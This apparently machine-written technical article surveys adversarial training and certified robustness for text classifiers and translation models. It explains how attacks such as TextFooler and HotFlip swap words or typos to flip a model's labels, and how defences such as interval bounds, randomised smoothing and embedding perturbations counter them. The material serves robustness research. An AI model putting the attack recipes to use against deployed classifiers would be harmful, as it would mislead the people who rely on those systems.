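# Adversarial Training for Text Classifiers and Translation Models: Methods and Evidence

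## What an adversarial input is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more reliable. During training, a program alters the inputs so that the current version of the model gets them wrong, and the model then learns from the altered inputs, often together with the originals. The method began in image recognition. Researchers have since applied it to text classifiers, which assign a label to a text (such as "positive" or "negative" for a review), and to neural machine translation, which uses a neural network to translate sentences from one language into another.

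People claim that adversarial training helps a model do better on clean data, meaning test inputs that nobody has altered, and fail less often on altered inputs. A method can deliver either improvement without the other, though papers often report them together. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported both for networks that read handwritten digits. Error on clean images fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%, and error on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

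### A film review and a Chinese sentence

A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, labelled the text "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When an attack program replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the label changed to negative, with 100% confidence. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce software for generating such attacks. Attacks on longer texts can replace several words. In one review from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), replacing "incredible" with "astonishing", "masterful" with "proficient" and "developed" with "crafted" changed the prediction from 93% positive to 58% negative. "Proficient" is weaker praise than "masterful", but the altered review is still clearly positive.

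Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) give an example from translation in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*. Their model translated a Chinese sentence as "he is a handicapped person, my daughter is in good health". When they replaced the Chinese character for "he" with the one for "she", the first clause became "one of her handicapped people".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model makes an error even though the correct answer is supposed to stay the same. The alteration is called a perturbation. The film reviews fit this definition well. The Chinese sentence fits it less well because its correct translation also changes, from "he" to "she", but the output is still an error because the rest of the clause was mistranslated too. Cheng and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any perturbed input, including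 those with accidental noise. Accidental noise is a separate test because nobody chose those errors to make the model fail.

### Why text differs from images

Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an image classifier by shifting every pixel by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The change is invisible, so nobody disputes that the correct label stays the same. Distance between images is also easy to define, for instance as the largest change to any one pixel.

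In text, however, words are discrete, so they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that readers will generally notice even one changed character, and that text has no standard measure of distance. Changing a word may also change the right answer. In their example, "he's very adversarial" becomes "he's very friendly", which reverses the meaning, so a translation model should produce a very different output. They therefore propose that an adversarial example for translation should preserve meaning in the source sentence and destroy it in the output.

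For classifiers, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require an adversarial text to change the model's label while people still give it the original one. The text should also keep its meaning and read naturally. Attack programs can only approximate these requirements. Jin and colleagues' program, TextFooler, accepts a replacement word if it is close to the original in a space of word vectors and has the same part of speech, and if a second model scores the whole text as similar enough. Passing such checks does not guarantee that the original label is still correct, as *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) acknowledges, and researchers dispute how often the label becomes wrong.

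### What the attacker can use

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters or gradients. A black-box attack only sees the model's outputs.

TextFooler is a black-box attack that deletes each word of the text in turn and records how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label drops. It then tries synonyms for the words, starting with the most influential, until the label flips. Against BERT on film reviews averaging 215 words, it needed an average of 1,134 queries per review and changed about 6% of the words. Morris and colleagues described 16 published attacks using the same four parts: a goal (such as a flipped label), constraints on what counts as a valid alteration, a way of generating candidate alterations, and a search method for choosing among them.

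A white-box attacker can skip most of this querying by using gradients. The model stores a vector, called a word embedding, for each word or word piece, and all later computation runs on these vectors. Because embeddings are continuous, unlike words, the attacker can compute the gradient of the model's loss (its error score on the correct answer) with respect to each embedding. This gradient gives the direction in which a small shift in the embedding would raise the loss fastest.

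There are two ways to use that direction. The attacker can look for a real word whose embedding lies roughly that way and put it in the text. Or a training program can skip words altogether and add a vector to the embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, took this second course. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss and $\epsilon$ for the permitted size, their perturbation is

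$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2},$$

a step of length $\epsilon$ straight uphill. The shifted embedding corresponds to no word, so no attacker could type it. Miyato and colleagues said as much, and offered the method only as regularisation, that is, as a way to keep a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. If training of this kind also protects against swapped words, that is something to establish by experiment; the method's design does not promise it.

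### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the data distribution, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most for each input. Training is the outer minimisation, which chooses the parameters that minimise the expected loss under these attacks. In text, $\delta$ can be a vector of limited length added to the embeddings. For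 word replacement, $x+\delta$ has no literal meaning, so the maximum is over all texts that the permitted replacements can produce.

An adversarial training program takes a batch of examples, searches for a change to each one that raises the model's loss, and then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. The update changes the model slightly, so the program has to search again for the next batch.

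The search is nearly always approximate. For continuous inputs, the usual method is projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps up the loss gradient and moves the perturbation back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves. For word substitutions, the number of candidates grows exponentially with sentence length. A 20-word sentence with ten synonyms for each word has $11^{20}$ versions, more than $10^{20}$. If the loss is small for every alteration in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack works, but a small loss on the alterations that one search found is much weaker evidence of robustness. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no alteration within a stated set can change the prediction. With randomised methods, the guarantee holds with a stated probability.

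Mądry and colleagues train on the altered inputs alone. The training program of Morris and colleagues does much the same: after some rounds on clean text, it puts altered texts in place of the originals. Other methods keep the originals and add a loss on clean data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a weighted sum,

$$\alpha \, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y),$$

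where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered input, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.5 without trying other values. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), a study of image classifiers, reports better results from such a mixture than from solving the min-max problem literally, because the clean-data term helps to keep accuracy on unaltered inputs. Miyato and colleagues likewise add their adversarial loss to the ordinary one.

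Adversarial training in this sense differs from generative adversarial training, in which a second network classifies translations as human or machine-made and the translation model is trained to produce output that the network classifies as human. *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2017) describes a system trained this second way.

### The translation model and its decoder input

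A classifier produces one label. A translation model produces a whole sentence, word by word, and so has more places to go wrong. The standard design has an encoder, which converts the embeddings of the source sentence into vectors that also reflect context, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The probability of a translation $y$ of source sentence $x$ is a product over its words:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

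Each word the model predicts depends on the source and on all the words before it. During training, those earlier words come from the reference translation, the human version that the model is learning to reproduce. The decoder input is this reference shifted by one place, with a start marker in front. To predict the fourth word, the decoder receives the first three reference words, even if it would have predicted different ones.

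In use, the decoder has no reference translation, so it continues from its own output. A wrong word then becomes part of the context for every later word. Once the model in the Chinese example had written "one of her", it could no longer finish the clause as "she is a handicapped person". An altered source sentence can cause the first error, and errors may then accumulate. Training on flawless decoder input does not prepare the model for this. Cheng and colleagues therefore alter both the source sentence and the decoder input during training, using a gradient-based procedure they call AdvGen. The method is called doubly adversarial training because it alters both inputs.

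### Scores for classifiers

Accuracy under attack is the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one. Attack success rate is the share of attacked examples on which the attack produces an error.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly before an attack and 45 correctly after it. Its accuracy under attack is 45%. The attack made 45 of the 90 initially correct predictions wrong, so its success rate on those texts is 50%. The success rate would be 45% if it were calculated over all 100 texts, and 55% if the ten texts misclassified from the start also counted as successes.

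Studies differ on which texts they count when calculating an attack's success rate, and their wording does not always make the choice clear. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines success rate as the number of successful alterations divided by the number of all texts attempted. For an undefended BERT model under TextFooler, it reports 94.5% clean accuracy, 19.1% accuracy under attack and a success rate of 79.6%. The drop of 75.4 points is 79.8% of 94.5, so the reported success rate fits a count over only the texts the model classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy under attack avoids this ambiguity and is safer to compare across studies.

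A model's accuracy under attack, which Jin and colleagues call after-attack accuracy, depends on the attack used. In their tests, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. An attack with fewer synonyms to choose from or a cap on queries would have reduced it less. The measured accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack of the same kind, and two models can be compared only if they faced the same attack under the same limits.

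### Scores for translations

A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so researchers score it against a reference. BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts shared word sequences. In the form that *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\Big( \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n \Big),$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $N$ is typically 4, and the $w_n$ are weights. The count has a ceiling: if the reference contains "the" twice, a third "the" in the output earns nothing. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

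BLEU gives credit only for exact matches, so "spotless" would count as wrong where the reference has "perfect". Scores also depend on technical choices such as how a program splits text into words. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) found that these choices often change the score by more than the gain reported for a new method. Cheng and colleagues ignore capitalization when scoring Chinese-to-English translations but not English-to-German ones, so even within their paper, only scores for the same language pair are comparable.

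In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) replaced word matching with a neural model that takes the source sentence, the output and the reference, and predicts how human judges would rate the output. On pairs of English-to-German translations that people had ranked, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for the best COMET model. By the formula they used, this means BLEU matched the human ranking on about 62% of the pairs and COMET on about 71%. Later work has kept finding COMET closer to human judgement, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) switches to it as the main measure partway through.

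COMET can be unreliable when outputs are badly broken, as they may be after an attack. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a version that scores translations from 0 to 1. A real English-to-German system scored 0.837, while a file of empty lines scored 0.335. Russian translations scored 0.853, and Ukrainian text submitted as Russian still scored 0.797. An outdated version of the software also gave the same German translations 0.796 instead of 0.837. The researchers advise running a word- or character-matching metric alongside COMET to catch such cases.

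Michel and colleagues judge whether an attack on a translation model was fair by adding two scores, since neither is enough alone. $s_{\text{src}}$ is the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1, and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ is the fraction of its original score that the translation loses. If the sum exceeds 1, the attack destroyed more meaning in the output than in the input. They measured both with chrF, which counts shared character sequences. For one French-to-English model, replacing words without restriction gave 0.74 + 0.26, almost exactly 1, so the output lost about as much meaning as the input. Swapping letters inside words gave 0.87 + 0.24, or about 1.1.

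## What theory predicts and what can be proved

Miyato and colleagues shift a text's embeddings by a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of the loss gradient. To first order, no other step of that length raises the loss more, and the reason for this also explains what training against the step does to a model.

### Small perturbations as a smoothness penalty

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at input $x$. For a short vector $\delta$,

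$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

Suppose the attacker may choose any $\delta$ in an L2 ball of radius $\epsilon$, meaning any vector of ordinary length at most $\epsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \delta$ cannot exceed $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along $g$. Hence

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2.$$

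Training on these perturbations is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the gradient. The penalty is large wherever the loss changes steeply with the input, so training favours smoother models. Random noise of the same length does not have this effect to first order, because it raises the loss about as often as it lowers it.

In a two-dimensional example, a text has embedding $x = (1, -0.5)$ and the correct label "positive". The model computes the score $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, which is 1 here, and predicts "positive" when $s > 0$. Its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, or 0.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is $-0.269 \times (3, 4)$, which has length 1.345. The worst step of length $\epsilon$ always points opposite to $(3,4)$ and lowers the score by $5\epsilon$, so the exact worst-case loss is easy to compute and compare with the estimate.

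| Radius $\epsilon$ | First-order estimate | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| 0.1 | 0.448 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 1.658 | 4.018 |

The penalty could help on clean data because test texts resemble training texts without matching them. If the loss is nearly flat around a training review, a new review with similar embeddings gets nearly the same prediction. The penalty also shrinks once the model classifies an example by a wide margin. If the score were 5 instead of 1, the gradient's length would be only 0.033. The penalty therefore mainly affects examples close to the boundary between labels. Its effect on test accuracy depends on whether texts with similar embeddings tend to share a correct label, which only experiments can show.

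None of this guarantees robustness to word swaps, because the embeddings of two synonyms can be far apart. Suppose a synonym moves the example from $(1, -0.5)$ to $(0.4, -1.3)$, a distance of 1. The score drops to −4 and the label flips. Training with $\epsilon = 0.1$ used perturbations no larger than a tenth of that distance. Swapping 20 words, each by a distance of 1, moves the text's sequence of embeddings by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

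### The argument that robustness costs accuracy

Some theory from computer vision predicts that robustness makes clean accuracy worse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a classification problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* for which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate on clean data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

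With $\eta = 0.1$, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 54% of the time, but the average of 900 of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.2$ can move each weak feature's mean from +0.1 to −0.1, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of an example with the opposite label, while the strong feature keeps its sign.

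Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean error $e$ has accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$ under this attack. With $p = 0.95$, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean examples, where it conflicts with the weak ones. Following it there is a mistake, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can do so in at most a fifth of these examples. The attack creates the same conflict in the other 95% of examples, where the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

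The theorem shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can exist, but not that text classifiers face one. The proof assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong. At $p = 1$, a classifier could use that feature alone and be both accurate and robust. The proof also assumes that the attacker can reverse all the weak evidence at once without changing the correct answer, which a synonym attack probably cannot do. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used a vocabulary of 50,000 words in which 24,389 had no permitted replacement, so an attacker limited to that list could not change the evidence those words carry.

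### Why nobody can check every text

A sentence in which 20 words have only 5 options each, counting the original word, has $5^{20}$ possible versions, about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. A program that classified a million versions per second would need three years to check them all. For the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, Jia and colleagues counted a median of $10^{31}$ permitted versions per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

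The worst text that a heuristic search finds therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how far off such a search can be. They used short texts and allowed few enough changes that a program could test every altered version, at most 1,436,026 per text. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences, the attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms or mistype up to three characters as a neighbouring key. In AG News, a set of news texts sorted by topic, the limit was two typos. The heuristic attack was HotFlip, a white-box method that uses gradients to choose replacements.

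The table gives the percentage accuracy for each kind of training. In the rows marked "all versions", a text counts as correct only if the model gets every permitted version right.

| Test | Ordinary training | Random alterations added | Adversarial (HotFlip) | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST typos, clean text | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| SST typos, HotFlip | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
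| SST typos, all versions | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST synonyms, clean text | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| SST synonyms, HotFlip | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| SST synonyms, all versions | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| AG News typos, clean text | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
| AG News typos, HotFlip | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| AG News typos, all versions | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

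The adversarially trained model appeared to be 74.9% accurate against typos in SST, but its true accuracy was 25.8%. It had learned to withstand HotFlip but remained vulnerable to typos that HotFlip missed. One missed typo changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" and flipped the prediction from negative to positive. For synonyms, the gap was only 2.2 points, probably because no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, few enough for a search to cover much of the set.

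On AG News, adversarial training raised true worst-case accuracy from 65.1% to 81.6%, and clean accuracy also rose by a point, so these results do not show the supposed trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

### Interval bound propagation

The models in the table's last column were trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP computes a range that must contain the model's output for every altered text, which avoids testing the texts one by one. It had already worked for image classifiers.

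Take a one-word text, "good", with "nice" and "fine" as permitted replacements. Let the embeddings be $(2,1)$ for "good", $(3,2)$ for "nice" and $(1,2)$ for "fine". The program then works forward through a tiny network:

1. It draws the smallest box around the three embeddings: $x_1$ lies in $[1,3]$ and $x_2$ in $[1,2]$.
2. The first layer computes $a = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$. The range of $a$ is $[1,4]$. For the lower end of $b$, the program combines the smallest $x_1$ with the largest $x_2$, and for the upper end it does the reverse, which gives $[-1,2]$.
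3. The network replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The program applies it to both ends of each range, so $a$ stays in $[1,4]$ and $b$ lies in $[0,2]$.
4. The output score is $s = a - b + 1.5$. Its lower end is $1 - 2 + 1.5 = 0.5$ and its upper end is $4 - 0 + 1.5 = 5.5$.

A score above zero means the label "positive". The whole range lies above zero, so none of the three words can change the label. The program has proved this without running the network on any of them.

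The true scores are 2.5, 4.5 and 3.5, so the range is much wider than necessary. The box contains points such as $(1,1)$ that belong to no word. The last step also combines the lowest $a$, at $(1,1)$, with the highest $b$, at $(3,1)$, although no single input produces both. If the constant in step 4 were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the true scores would still all be positive, but the range would be $[-0.5, 4.5]$ and the proof would fail. IBP never certifies a text wrongly, but it often fails to certify a safe text.

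This slack accumulates with depth. The width of a linear layer's output range is the sum of its input widths, each times the absolute value of its weight, so input changes that could have cancelled add up instead. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers.

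### Training with the bounds

On a model trained in the ordinary way, the ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained models to make them narrow. With $u(x,y)$ for the upper end of the loss range, they minimised

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,u(x,y),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight on the worst case. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst text that a search happened to find. This objective lowers a ceiling on the loss over all permitted texts, including those that no search would find.

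Jia and colleagues started training with the box shrunk to the original word, then let it grow to full size. Using the full box from the start lowered certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which the bounds prove the prediction right under every permitted alteration, by 5 points. They also added a trainable layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into a tighter box. Without it, certified accuracy on their development data never exceeded 52.2%. To cover more kinds of network, they derived ranges for multiplication and for softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions.

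They compared three ways of training on IMDB reviews. For a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters to every run of neighbouring words, ordinary training gave 89% clean accuracy but 7.9% accuracy under a genetic attack, which repeatedly mutates and recombines altered texts. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 35.2%. Training with the bounds raised it to 75.0%, with a certified accuracy of 74.2%, but lowered clean accuracy to 81%.

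True worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For the certified CNN, that means between 74.2% and 75.0% on the 1,000 reviews tested. For the CNN trained on random alterations, the range is much wider, from 0.3% to 35.2%. An LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory, reached 63.0% certified accuracy and 64.7% under attack. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%. That model had 79% clean accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary training.

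The cause of the drop in accuracy from 89% to 81% is unclear. It could be the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved, but the certified CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it wider or deeper did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the loss.

Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who can change only a few symbols. A box around all the synonyms is too large for this case, because it also contains texts in which every word has changed. They instead started from the region spanned by the original text and every version with a single change, with each change stretched by a factor of $k$, the number of changes allowed. This region contains every text with up to $k$ changes, because each such text is an average of $k$ of these points, counting the original once for each unused change.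 The program passes each point through the first layer and continues with ordinary intervals.

The advantage of this training over adversarial training depended on the size of the attack set. Against typos in SST, clean accuracy was 4.8 points lower but worst-case accuracy was 47.3 points higher. Against synonyms, clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points and worst-case accuracy rose by only 1.9, a poor tradeoff unless the proof itself matters. The networks had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could prove anything useful for translation.

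Other methods train inside the convex hull of each word's synonyms, which is a tighter region than the box. They search this region using gradients, so they don't prove that the model is robust.

### Guarantees from random voting

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The proof concerns this vote and doesn't require tracing ranges through the network, so it applies to classifiers of any depth or design, including BERT.

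SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes random copies of a text by replacing every word with a random word from a pool of similar words, then takes a vote of the classifier's labels for the copies. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the synonym's pool overlaps with the original word's pool. Suppose the two pools are equally large and share 95% of their members. The random copies of the original and altered texts can then be paired so that they agree at that position 95% of the time. With three swapped words, the paired copies agree completely at least $0.95^3$, or about 86%, of the time, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than about 14 points. A label that wins 70% of a two-way vote therefore still wins with at least 55%. With ten swapped words, the share can change by up to 40 points, and only a label with more than 90% of the vote is guaranteed to win.

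RanMASK, which Zeng, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides words instead of replacing them. Each copy leaves a few randomly chosen words visible and puts a blank marker in place of the rest. If every word the attacker changed is hidden, the altered copy is identical to the original copy. For a text of $n$ words with $k$ left visible and $d$ changed, the probability of this is

$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

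If RanMASK leaves 2 words of a 20-word text visible and an attacker has changed 3, the chance that both visible words are unchanged is 136/190, or about 72%, so no label's share can move by more than about 28 percentage points. This limit holds whichever words the attacker inserts, so RanMASK needs no synonym list. The drawback is that the classifier has to label texts with most of their words missing.

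Neither method can classify all possible random copies, so a program classifies a sample and allows for sampling error. Suppose 700 of 1,000 copies receive the same label. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the label's true share is above 64.1% with 99.9% confidence. Subtracting the 14.3 points from the three-swap example leaves just under half, so the program cannot issue a certificate. With 7,000 of 10,000 copies, the lower bound rises to 68.1%, which is high enough for a certificate.

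The 99.9% figure describes the reliability of the sampling, not the attacker's chance of success. For a given text, the program will issue a false certificate at most once in 1,000 runs on average. If the estimated limit is correct, no permitted alteration can change the winner of the full vote. But in use, the system also estimates the winner from a sample, so it can occasionally return a different label when the vote is close.

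Both methods need noise strong enough to cover the attack, and that noise can reduce clean accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as it gained some robustness, and attributes the drop to SAFER's pools connecting many words with unrelated meanings. It also reports certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews for its own smoothing method, about 7 points above the next best method on each.

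### Bounding how fast the output can change

Recent work returns to the gradient and bounds it over all inputs. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a Growth Bound Matrix $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$, whatever the input. It follows that

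$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

In the two-dimensional example above, the bounds on the score are 3 and 4. The worst step of length 0.1 was $(-0.06, -0.08)$, so the score can change by at most $3 \times 0.06 + 4 \times 0.08 = 0.5$, and it changed by exactly that amount. Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss.

Bouri and Saoud derived the matrix for a convolutional layer, for one step of an LSTM and for one step of S4, a newer type of sequence model. On IMDB, their CNN had 90.2% clean accuracy, slightly above the 89.7% from ordinary training, and between 76.3% and 84.3% under three attacks. A bidirectional LSTM had 89.6% clean accuracy and 84.3% under one of these attacks, PSO, which searches over combinations of replacements. Each pass through the training data took 25 seconds for that LSTM, compared with nearly five minutes with IBP.

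The paper describes 84.3% as certified robust accuracy, but this is the accuracy under the PSO attack, and the paper tabulates no certified accuracy. For the bidirectional LSTM, the training code also computes the matrix only for the last step in each direction. Swapping a word early in a review changes the memory that reaches that step, and the matrix does not limit the size of that change. The results are evidence about three attacks, but they do not prove that the models are robust.

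Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a Smooth Growth Bound Tensor $T$, which bounds second derivatives and so limits how quickly the gradient itself can change. Their guarantee is

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

The paper claims tighter certified robustness, but for a given model its bound can never be tighter than the earlier one, because it adds a non-negative term to the same sum. Any benefit must come from how the extra penalty affects training. ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty does nothing for CNNs that use it, and the researchers used a smooth activation function instead.

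Their headline result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, compared with 67.3% for the 2025 method. The 90.7% is again accuracy under PSO, and it counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Those were 63.3% of all texts, so the model still classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The 67.3% is copied from the 2025 paper, which mentions no such restriction. If the 67.3% covers all texts, the newer method did worse, and the same conversion makes it worse in all twelve comparisons of the two methods.

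### What a guarantee covers

A certificate holds only for the alterations its designers assumed. Jia and colleagues allowed each word to be replaced by one of up to eight neighbours, with no insertions or deletions. Huang and colleagues allowed a few synonym substitutions or typos from adjacent keys. A proof does not cover an attacker who uses a different synonym list, and Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume access to the attacker's list. In their comparison, a BERT classifier defended with SAFER kept 9.5% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, while an undefended one kept 10.3%.

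Enlarging the assumed set of word swaps makes the proof harder and can make the guarantee undesirable, because the set may then include words that change the right answer. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, so that swapping them could not change the model's output. But grouping each word with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on put 19,122 words in a single group that included "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible".

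## Classifier experiments that perturb word embeddings

Most of the certified classifiers above lost some clean accuracy in exchange for protection. In 2016, Miyato and colleagues instead perturbed the word embeddings of a text classifier to reduce its errors on clean text, and they made no claim about protection against attackers. Their method and its successors FreeLB and SMART, both from 2019, raised scores on clean text. Most of these experiments did not include attacks on the trained model.

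### One training step

The classifier was an LSTM. A training step works like this:

1. The program normalises the embeddings. It subtracts the average embedding and divides by the standard deviation, counting each word as often as it occurs in the training data.
2. It runs the model on the text's normalised embeddings $s$ and computes the loss on the correct label.
3. It computes $g$, the gradient of that loss with respect to all the embeddings in the text together.
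4. It adds $r = \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ to the embeddings.
5. It runs the model on $s + r$ and computes the loss again.
6. It updates the parameters to lower the sum of the two losses, treating $r$ as fixed.

Without normalisation, training could lower the adversarial loss without making the model any more stable. Suppose training multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the weights of the next layer by 100. All predictions would stay the same, but a step of length $\epsilon$ would be a hundredth as large relative to the embeddings, and the gradient penalty from the previous section would shrink by the same factor. Normalisation prevents this by fixing the scale of the embeddings. Normalisation alone did not reduce the error rate on IMDB film reviews, which was 7.39% with it and 7.33% without.

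A perturbation of length $\epsilon = 5$ worked well on IMDB. After normalisation, a typical embedding of 256 coordinates has length 16, and the embeddings of an average review of 239 words have a combined length of about 247, so the perturbation is about 2% as long as the input.

### Virtual adversarial training

Steps 2 and 3 require the correct label. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced for images in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, uses the model's own prediction instead. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities $p$ before the perturbation and $q$ after it:

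$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree. If a perturbation lowers the predicted probability that a review is positive from 90% to 60%, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25$, or about 0.23. This calculation doesn't require the review's true label, so the program can also train on unlabelled text.

The search for the worst perturbation starts from a small random vector $d$, because the divergence is at its minimum when there is no perturbation, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. For small $r$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, so the gradient at $d$ is approximately $Hd$. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains that multiplying by $H$ stretches $d$ most along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction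 to which the prediction is most sensitive. For example, if $H$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, then $d = (1,1)$ becomes $(9,1)$, which points mostly in the sensitive direction. Repeating the multiplication would bring it closer, but the text experiments used a single round. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reports that the extra loss requires no more than two pairs of forward and backward passes.

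### The random-noise control

Any noise added during training can reduce overfitting, so a lower error rate doesn't show that the adversarial direction matters. Miyato and colleagues therefore ran controls that replaced the adversarial vectors with scaled random ones. All the models in the table started from the same kind of language-model pretraining on labelled and unlabelled reviews.

| Training | Reviews perturbed | IMDB test error |
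|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 7.39% |
| Random perturbation | labelled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | labelled | 6.21% |
| Random perturbation | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |
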